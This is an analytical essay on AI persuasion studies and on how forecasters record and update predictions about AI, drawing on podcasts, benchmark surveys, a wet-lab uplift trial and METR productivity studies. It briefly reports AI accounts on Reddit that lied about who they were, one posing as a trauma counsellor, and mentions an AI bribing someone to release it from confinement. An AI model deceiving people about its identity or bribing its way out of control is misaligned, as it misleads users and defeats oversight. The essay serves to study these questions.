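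The donation experiment is the best direct evidence that AI changes more than survey answers. The chatbot raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and it also raised the average gift among those who gave. Linch fairly objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to larger ones. The later decay matters less for donations than for opinions, since a charity keeps the money even if the donor's enthusiasm fades the next day. Similarly, a vote cast soon after a conversation would still count if the effect later faded.

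Linch also gives evidence that laboratory tests can underestimate AI. In an internal OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich then covertly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions, and the accounts reached the 98th percentile of users. The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because the contractors judged the quality of arguments while the forum experiment counted changed minds. But the accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Ethical experiments can't allow such lies, so they can underestimate how persuasive AI would be in a dishonest campaign.

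The Reddit case also shows that AI can persuade people without their noticing that they are reading an AI. But it doesn't solve the attention problem, because people go to that forum to have their views challenged.

Some AI persuasion may be too diffuse to show up in election results. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of them discuss politics. If those conversations move people in different directions, or move everyone slightly over several years, no party will see a late swing. The newest models have also had little time to affect anything. Both explanations are reasonable, but people could offer them just as easily if AI persuasion had no effect. A forecaster should therefore treat them as reasons to keep the range wide, but not as evidence of an effect.

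### Repetition, rivals and trust

Most of the experiments measured the effect of one conversation. In the expert study's follow-up, 14% of the AI's effect on opinions remained after 5 to 10 months. If what remained of each conversation added up, seven conversations would leave a lasting change about as large as the immediate effect of one. But repetition could bore people, or fail to move them further once they had heard the main arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues say that real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, and that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure.

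The participants also heard from only one persuader. In an election, a voter may hear from chatbots on both sides. If the net effect were simply the difference between the two, equally persuasive models would cancel each other out, and a side with ten times the compute would gain a net 1.59 points on the pooled line. The gap between rivals would then matter more than their overall level of persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers would have power even if both sides had equal access, because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

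Trust could weaken or strengthen the effect. Tadepalli argues that participants treat the chatbot as a credible source by default, while people on social media don't. People may also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-written. There is little evidence of this so far, and the research Hackenburg and colleagues cite did not find that labelling a message as AI-generated made it less persuasive. Participants also weren't good at spotting errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. If people come to rely on an assistant for everyday advice, they may trust it more at the start of a political conversation than participants trusted any unfamiliar persuader in these experiments.

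### How low could the ceiling be?

The best case for a low ceiling on persuasion is that several limits apply at once. Scale adds only about 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, and each further tenfold increase is harder to finance. People can read only so much in 15 minutes. True and relevant facts also run out, which the UK AI Security Institute suggests may be why chatbots that make more claims make less accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories of communication predict hard limits on how far people can be persuaded. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that what they change is how much of this can take place. If so, a larger model has no hidden superhuman technique to discover.

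The best case against a low ceiling is that researchers have hardly tried to find one. Their most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training reached 15.9 points, estimated from just 500 conversations. The method for choosing replies compared only drafts written under the same prompt, and the team expects choosing across prompts to work better. In the expert study, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. All these results came from conversations that mostly lasted less than half an hour, with chatbots that had no relationship with the person and no second chance to persuade them.

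The case for a low ceiling is fairly strong for the gains from scale alone in short text conversations. It is much weaker for AI persuasion as a whole, because post-training and format have already produced gains as large as those expected from a hundredfold increase in compute. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by giving models of very different sizes the same post-training and having them make the same number of claims per conversation. If the larger models still persuaded more people, the volume of information could not be the whole explanation, and the reading-speed limit would matter less.

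## How do forecasters register expectations and revise them after a result?

Before they see a study's result, forecasters write down what they expect it to be, how wrong they might be, and the date. Some also write down how each possible result would change their view of a larger question. When the result arrives, they compare it with the forecast and restate their view. Two economists do this informally on a podcast, where they once read the single-message persuasion study. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, did it more formally by asking 77 forecasters to predict the result of a trial of AI help for laboratory novices. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI help to succeed, but only about 5% did. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major disease outbreak then fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

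### Why the forecast has to come first

Results tend to look obvious to people who already know them, and often the opposite result would have looked obvious too. A reader who learns that persuasion shows diminishing returns to model size can say that scaling curves always flatten, but could have explained growing returns just as easily by saying that larger models get better at everything. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* quotes Paul Lazarsfeld, who wrote about 70 years earlier that "something is wrong with the entire argument of 'obviousness.'" A written forecast limits such hindsight because anyone can compare it with what the forecaster later claims to have expected.

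In *Predict science to improve science*, the economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) argued for keeping records of expectations across whole research fields. Researchers often judge a new result by how surprising it is, but they have no systematic way to record what their field believed beforehand or how those beliefs changed afterwards. The three economists launched an online platform to collect predictions before studies begin.

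Recorded predictions also give researchers a more useful baseline than zero. Suppose experts expect a chatbot to shift opinion by 8 points, and an experiment finds a shift of 1 point with a 95% interval of −1 to 3. Because the interval includes zero, a journal may reject the study as a null result, even though the shift is far smaller than experts expected and should change their minds. *Predict science to improve science* argues that comparing results with the average expert prediction could therefore reduce the bias against publishing null results.

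Records like these also show who predicts well. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found that academic rank, citations and field did not make experts more accurate. Experts as a group did better than non-experts, except at ranking treatments by effectiveness. The best non-experts beat the experts on new predictions. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed 100 projects and again found no benefit from expertise in the relevant field. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger.

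In the 2018 study, more confident forecasters were somewhat more accurate, especially among non-experts, but in the study of 100 projects they were less accurate. These mixed results give little reason to weight the most confident forecasters more heavily when combining forecasts.

### What a usable record contains

A usable record of a forecast needs a measurable quantity, a range of values with probabilities, and a date. The podcast *Justified Posteriors* is a good source of examples because its hosts, Seth Benzell of Chapman University and Andrey Fradkin of Boston University, work out their forecasts aloud. According to Krass, in *Economics and AI Meet on ‘Justified Posteriors’ Podcast*, they started it in late 2024 and asked whether their first reading had changed their beliefs. Fradkin explained in Marginal Revolution's *New AI and economics podcast* (2025) that they state their priors,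 read a paper, discuss it, and then update them.

If a forecast doesn't name a measurable quantity, it can be unclear which result would test it. This happened in an episode of Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, *Justified Posteriors*, about an experiment that replaced Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones around the 2020 US election. Benzell gave a probability of about two-thirds that Facebook's algorithms had put a "thumb on the scale". Fradkin, who expected tiny effects, asked in which direction, and which variable in the data would show it. Benzell said he meant partly that the algorithms favoured the left and partly that they increased polarisation. The study tested only the second claim. It found almost no effect on polarisation, and the episode notes describe the resulting change of mind as one of the biggest in the podcast's history.

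The hosts defined their question better in an episode on METR's time horizons. They asked when an AI would be able to complete a month of human work without help, which they defined as writing a solid second draft of an economics paper, given the data and a research question. Both put the chance at 50% within five years. Within ten years, Benzell put it above 90% and Fradkin was almost certain. Someone still has to judge whether a draft is solid, but readers would disagree about far fewer cases with this definition.

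Writing the number down also prevents small errors. In another episode, the hosts gave about a one in a thousand chance to an economic model's projection that world output would grow 23% in 2027. Fradkin twice called the figure 27%. The error matters little for a projection they considered so unlikely, but it would matter if the forecast were close to the outcome.

The date of a forecast shows whether the forecaster could have known the result. In an episode about whether students say in public what they believe in private, Benzell admitted that he was looking at the results while stating his priors. Fradkin had written his down beforehand, including a gap of about 10% between public and private views on removing Confederate statues. Both hosts stated their priors before discussing the results, but only Fradkin's are a registered forecast.

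A fuller record also includes conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one outcome if another occurs. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether any chatbot will exceed an average persuasive effect of 20 points by the end of 2028. A new study will soon report how much persuasive effect rises with each tenfold increase in compute. The forecaster could write this table before the study appears. The probabilities are invented.

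| Gain reported by the study | Probability of that result | Chance of a 20-point chatbot, given that result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 point | 20% | 10% |
| 1 to 2.5 points | 65% | 20% |
| Above 2.5 points | 15% | 40% |

The current probability must equal the average of the last column, weighted by the middle column, which here is 0.2 × 10% + 0.65 × 20% + 0.15 × 40%, or 21%. A forecaster who had separately written down 35% would know before the study came out that at least one of the numbers was wrong. If the study reported a gain of 0.8 points, a forecaster following the table would cut the probability from 21% to 10%, unless something else relevant had happened in the meantime.

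### How far the podcast's hosts moved

When a record includes both the prior and the posterior, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives the likelihood ratio implied by the change. The notes for the Justified Posteriors episode on AI in job interviews list enough numbers to calculate this ratio.

| Claim | Host | Before | After | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI works for call-centre hiring | Benzell | 40% | 90% | 13.5 |
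| AI works for call-centre hiring | Fradkin | 20% | 75% | 12 |
| AI works for general interviews | Fradkin | 1% | 5% | 5.2 |
| AI will significantly improve job matching in 5 to 10 years | Fradkin | 55% | 55% | 1 |

On call centres, the hosts started far apart but treated the evidence as about equally strong. Fradkin's move from 1% to 5% was much smaller in percentage points than his move from 20% to 75%, but it implies that he found the evidence about five times as probable if AI works for general interviews as if it doesn't. He stayed low because he thought employers would first have to reorganise all of hiring. On job matching, Benzell started slightly more optimistic than Fradkin and rose by one percentage point.

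Some records are less complete. In their notes for an episode on an evaluation of AI at knowledge work, the hosts, Benzell and Fradkin, report only that they raised their estimate of the AI's "win rate" from 10% to between 25% and 30%. Because they give a single pair of numbers for two people, readers cannot tell whether they disagreed.

### The persuasion episode

Justified Posteriors' *Scaling Laws Meet Persuasion*, released on 3 June 2025, discusses the single-message study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The hosts stated priors on whether language models show diminishing returns as their parameter count rises, and on existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

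Fradkin began by saying that scaling laws show diminishing returns by definition. Benzell replied that a straight line on log-log axes doesn't show whether returns diminish, and Fradkin agreed. Whether they do depends on the exponent. Fradkin then argued for diminishing returns on the grounds that each additional observation in statistics usually adds less than the last, and that persuasion has a natural cap, since a message that already persuades 99% of people can hardly improve. He allowed that returns must grow at some early stage, because a model too weak to write coherent English persuades nobody. Past that point he was "pretty confident" that they shrink, and Benzell roughly agreed.

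Benzell added that he expected a log-log relationship between model size and almost any outcome, so that each tenfold increase in size improves the outcome by a constant percentage. This forecast is more specific than "diminishing returns", and it differs from the paper's logarithmic law, in which each tenfold increase adds a constant number of points. Suppose the persuasive effect is 4 points for a small model and 5.2 for one ten times larger. After two more tenfold increases, Benzell's rule gives 8.8 points and the logarithmic law gives 7.6. Both show diminishing returns per parameter, so the study's headline finding could not show which was right. Asking for the expected effect at a given size would have tested Benzell's view much better.

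The hosts had also heard a clue to the result before they gave their prior on returns, because Fradkin had just read out the paper's title, which contains the words "diminishing returns". *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* had reported the finding in its abstract almost a year earlier. The hosts may well have held the same view before they heard of the study, and their arguments don't depend on it. But listeners can't measure how surprised they were, because there is no dated forecast from before they knew the answer.

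The episode notes give Benzell 60% confidence that super-persuasive AI "might be the top existential risk", and Fradkin less than 1%. Taken literally, this means Benzell thought persuasion was more likely than not to be the largest threat to humanity's survival. He could believe that and still think all such threats were small, so the figure is not a 60% chance of catastrophe. The wording is loose, though, because "might be" already expresses uncertainty and the 60% adds a second layer. If the hosts instead meant the chance that persuasion poses an existential risk at all, Benzell's 60% would be much more alarming.

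The hosts also disagreed about whether persuasion means only rhetoric or also includes mathematical proofs and incentives, such as an AI offering someone money to release it from confinement. According to the notes, this discussion shaped everything that followed, and it should have affected the priors too. An AI that can bribe people is more dangerous than one that can only argue, so a wider definition makes a high probability easier to defend. Different definitions could therefore explain part of the gap between 60% and less than 1%. The study tested only written arguments, so it provided no evidence about bribery.

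Even if the hosts had agreed on a definition, one study could not have brought them to the same forecast. Odds of 60 to 40 are about 150 times as high as odds of 1 to 99, so for Benzell to reach Fradkin's position, the result would have had to be at least 150 times as likely if Fradkin was right as if Benzell was. Diminishing returns to the size of models that write short messages are much weaker evidence than that, since both hosts expected them anyway.

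Other research they discussed gave them reasons to revise their expectations in either direction. In one experiment, dialogue with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect persisted for months. They also cited David Shor's work on political messaging as evidence that even experts are very bad at guessing which messages will persuade people without extensive testing. The experiment supports Benzell's worry, while Shor's work is mostly a reason for anyone forecasting persuasion to use a wide range.

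The summary in the episode notes gives neither host's posteriors nor the reasons for them. It refers readers to the recording, and the timestamps allot 80 seconds to this near the end. The summary therefore doesn't show whether the study moved Benzell from 60%, which makes it a much weaker record than the notes on job interviews.

The same notes also contain a mistaken claim of a plateau at around 70 billion parameters. This error would matter for an update on existential risk, because a real plateau would be fairly strong evidence against super-persuasive models, and a line that keeps rising is weaker evidence. Anyone who relied on the notes alone would probably have updated too much.

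### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey avoided several of these problems. It began in August 2025, when Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, told the institute about a trial it was running (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Before the results were in, Active Site wanted forecasters to predict them and to state how different results would change their estimates of biological risk.

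The trial tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One could use the internet but no language models, and the other could also use language models available in summer 2025, including some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks within the eight-week study.

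The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecast of that share.

| Group | Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| Biosecurity experts and virologists together | 47 | 20% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% |
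| Actual result | – | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The trial found no statistically significant difference between its two arms.

Nearly all of the surprise came from the novices with AI help. The percentages match five successes among 76 people in the internet-only group and four among 77 in the AI group. If each person without AI had a 12% chance of success, five or fewer would have succeeded about 9% of the time, so chance could easily explain that miss. If each person with AI had a 27% chance, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' estimate of 16%, it would have been about 0.4%.

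The trial fairly firmly rules out help on the scale the median forecaster expected, but it does not show that the models gave no help. If the true success rate in the AI group were 10%, there would still be four or fewer successes about 11% of the time.

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, with and without AI, and Parry and colleagues conclude that they were the most accurate group. But the virologists were closer on the ratio between the two rates. Going by the medians, the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The actual rate was slightly lower with AI. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do with or without AI. In percentage points, the two groups expected similar increases, 10 for the virologists and 8 for the superforecasters. Anyone registering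 a question should therefore state whether forecasts will be scored on the success rates, the difference between them or their ratio.

The groups are also too small to rank with confidence. None of the four significance tests that Parry and colleagues report between groups reached the 5% threshold. The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for the AI group (p = 0.065). When the team repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples. The team calls this robust, but the order could have differed in almost a quarter of the samples. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that expertise in a field does not make people better at predicting its experiments.

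### What the forecasters changed afterwards

Before they knew the trial's results, the forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or a deliberate release, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results.

| Forecasters | Lowered their estimate | Left it unchanged | Raised it | Median before | Median after |
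|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 most accurate on the trial | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| Other 50 | 20 | 22 | 8 | not given | not given |
| All 65 | 26 | 30 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Among the most accurate forecasters, 40% lowered their estimates, the same share as among the others. If surprise had driven the revisions, the accurate group should have revised less often. But that group had only 15 people, so the match could be chance, and defining it as the top 20% was arbitrary, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge. Accurate forecasters can also have good reason to revise, because someone who thought a low success rate likely but was not sure learns something when it is confirmed.

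The drop in the median is smaller than the uncertainty around it. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A footnote gives the starting median as 0.3% for the 65 people who answered both surveys and 0.2% for all 77, although the main text attributes the 0.3% to the full sample. If the footnote is right, leaving out 12 people moved the median as much as the trial did. Comparing the same 65 people before and after avoids that problem, but the discrepancy shows that little can be concluded from a change of 0.1 percentage points.

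The survey doesn't show that the trial alone caused the changes. By the second survey, the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, and three months had passed. A forecaster with an unusually high estimate might have lowered it to be closer to the group. The same influences could explain some of the nine increases, which are otherwise puzzling because most forecasters found the result lower than expected. A control group that saw the others' estimates but not the trial's results would have separated the effect of the results from these other influences.

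### Do the revisions fit the conditional forecasts?

The direction fits, but Parry and colleagues report conditional forecasts for a different trial. They asked forecasters to imagine a 2026 repeat with the same design and sample size but newer models, and to estimate the outbreak risk under several possible results.

| Imagined success rate with AI in 2026 | Median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 |
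|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, with 5% for the internet-only group | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A tenfold increase in the success rate roughly quadruples the estimated risk. The forecasters evidently thought the trial was relevant to the risk of an outbreak, but that other factors mattered too. A person who can complete the core tasks may not want to cause harm, and many outbreaks could start without help from AI. The forecasters saw a closer link between success in the trial and novices' ability to complete a longer protocol from start to finish. After the results, they also cut their forecasts of that ability notably more than their forecasts of outbreak risk.

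The median forecaster had expected about 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025, but only about 5% did. In the table, the estimated risk falls from 0.7% at a 25% success rate to 0.3% at 5%, a factor of 2.3. The forecasters' actual estimates fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a factor of 1.5. This rough comparison suggests that they revised by less than their own conditional forecasts implied.

Rounding alone could account for the gap. A median reported as 0.3% could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35%, and one reported as 0.2% anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, so the true median could have fallen by any factor from just over 1 to 2.3. Rounding also makes the conditional forecasts imprecise, since 0.7% and 0.3% are compatible with any factor from about 1.9 to 3.

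A forecaster could also reasonably respond less to the 2025 trial than to an imagined one in 2026. The question was about outbreaks in 2028, when the models of summer 2025 would be old. A poor result with old models doesn't show how well newer ones would do, while a strong result in 2026 would show that models had the ability two years before the period in question.

The overall level of risk is harder to reconcile with the conditional forecasts. As in the earlier persuasion example, a person's overall probability should be the average of their conditional ones. Someone who gave 0.3% for a success rate of 5%, and higher figures for higher rates, should have had an overall estimate above 0.3% while a high success rate still seemed likely. The median overall estimate in the first survey was only 0.3% or 0.2%. But the median answers to different questions can come from different people, so checking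 whether any individual was inconsistent would require each forecaster's full set of answers. A better test would also ask for conditional forecasts about the trial under way, then reveal its result before showing anyone the other forecasts.

### What the forecasters expect from a repeat

Most forecasters lowered their expectations for future trials after learning the 2025 results. For a repeat in 2026, their median forecast was a 7% success rate in the AI group, with the middle half of forecasts between 6% and 7.5%. For 2030, the median was 11%, with the middle half between 8% and 15%. They still expected newer models to help more, but expected the improvement to be slow.

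The range of 6% to 7.5% describes how much the forecasters disagreed, so it is not a prediction interval for the result. In a group of 77 people, each success adds 1.3 percentage points, and only five successes would give a rate within that range. If the true success rate were exactly 7%, a repeat would produce five successes only about 18% of the time. Eight or more, a rate above 10%, would occur by chance about one time in six. Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk also converged after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. Such agreement makes a group's central forecast easier to state, but each forecaster's range still has to allow for chance in the trial and for models that improve faster than expected.

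## How accurate have forecasts of AI results been, and how did forecasters respond?

Forecasters have predicted benchmark scores more accurately than AI's practical effects. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, although forecasts from 2022 had been far too low. In a METR study of experienced programmers, economists and machine-learning experts expected AI tools to cut working time by nearly 40%, but the programmers took 19% longer with the tools. Forecasters also underestimated the revenue of three leading AI companies in 2025, expecting only about half of what they reached. Some forecasters have since changed their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, partly because of new results and partly because they revised their models.

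### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked people to forecast where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios and timelines. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

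| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
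| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The largest benchmark miss was Cybench, where the result was 20 points above the median. Epoch suggests two causes, based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Some people didn't extrapolate the existing trend and reasoned only that the tasks sounded hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny.

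Epoch also calls the OSWorld forecast "fairly close", but it wrote that when the recorded result was 66.3%. The result has since been corrected to 72.6%, so the forecast was 12.6 points too low. OSWorld is also an awkward benchmark to forecast, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about 10% of tasks use live data from the web.

The last column is a rough check on whether forecasters' ranges were wide enough. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result, very close to the 80% expected if the intervals were well calibrated. However, only about a third of the people who answered each question gave a usable interval, and they may have been the more careful ones. All the intervals for a question are also checked against the same result, so the five benchmarks provide only five tests of calibration, however many people took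 part.

### Why some misses warrant little updating

On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected a gain of 16 points, and the best model gained 9. Epoch argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much, because it thinks their reasons for expecting fast progress were broadly right: the tasks suit reasoning models, companies optimise for this benchmark, and scores often climb quickly once they start rising. Flawed questions probably didn't limit the best score to 81%, because the models Epoch had tested solved 87% of the problems between them. Epoch can't fully explain the shortfall and says it might be chance.

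That argument applies to the group's median forecast. A forecaster who was confident the score would exceed 90% has more reason to reconsider than one whose range included 81%.

The survey also found no clear difference in accuracy between people with short timelines and people with long ones. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. On the AI research benchmarks, their average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for those who expected it later. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

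These results are weak evidence about timelines partly because people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who has fairly short timelines, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree partly over how well benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI, and a year of fast benchmark gains could leave that disagreement unresolved.

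The best score on FrontierMath was 2% until OpenAI announced about 25% for o3, a reasoning model like o1, while the forecasting survey was still open. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Forecasters slightly over-updated, as Epoch notes, but the later median was still much closer to the result than the earlier one. The overall median of 40% was accurate, probably partly by luck, because it combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high.

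The Epoch reviewer made the same mistake on a larger scale. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50% and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. He now says he gave too much weight to o3's jump and assumed that models would solve the problems in order of their official difficulty. The starting figure was also inflated relative to the final one, because it came from OpenAI's own measurement of o3, while the forecast was judged on Epoch's tests. o3's highest score on those tests was about 18.7%.

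### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average squared difference between the median probabilities and the outcomes (counting each increase as 1) was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude much.

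The fourth rating was for persuasion, and the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that it would rise from medium to high. That forecast can't be scored because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. This can happen to forecasts about a company's classification even when the underlying ability is measurable, as the persuasion experiments show.

The revenue forecasts were the least accurate. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Most of the error would remain even with the correct starting figure. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but actual revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8, to $30.4 billion.

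Respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem to roughly quadruple, but it rose by about half at most. Epoch suspects that many respondents picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

### Earlier forecasts were much too low

Forecasters had a poor record before they did well on 2025 benchmarks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about threats to humanity (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to have known answers, four of which concerned AI performance.

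| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every row. If the four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four, so the results weren't independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

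These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. The institute notes that the tournament favoured such rules, since many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result is still some evidence against departing from a fitted trend on a hunch.

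Accuracy on these questions also did not help determine whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. The correlations between short-run accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero.

### The expert panel's forecasts

The institute now asks similar questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, but events have already made a few of the answers out of date.

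One forecast was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

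A reader's comment under that article cautioned that the set had only 15 problems, which means GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the best of several such models would do so more often. The forecast was probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to determine by how much.

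FrontierMath is a clearer case. In 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its first three tiers to reach 75% by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier, which Epoch had corrected that June. This result doesn't formally settle the forecast, which covered only the easier tiers, but a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems is unlikely to score below 75% on the rest.

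The panel also expected METR's time horizons to grow too slowly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, when the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the increase that the panel expected over eight months had therefore happened within three weeks of the survey opening.

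The same experts expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than six months if the horizon doubled every four months.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

Benchmarks don't measure how much an AI tool helps someone at work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16 programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average.

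The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The team then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, most programmers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The team also described the study's design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them for accurate forecasts.

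| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The 95% interval around the result ran from 2% to 39% longer. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few programmers, but a 39% reduction in time is far outside that range.

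The programmers predicted how long each task would take reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and using it for months barely changed their minds. After the trial, they still believed it had saved them a fifth of their time.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers expected too much of the tools and already knew their code very well. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. Its output was also unreliable, and programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Several of these conditions would not apply to someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code, so the team warned against applying the result to programming in general. They added that better models might well speed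 up these same programmers.

They may have done so within months. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original group 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and the first also includes the 24% saving that programmers had forecast for the earlier trial.

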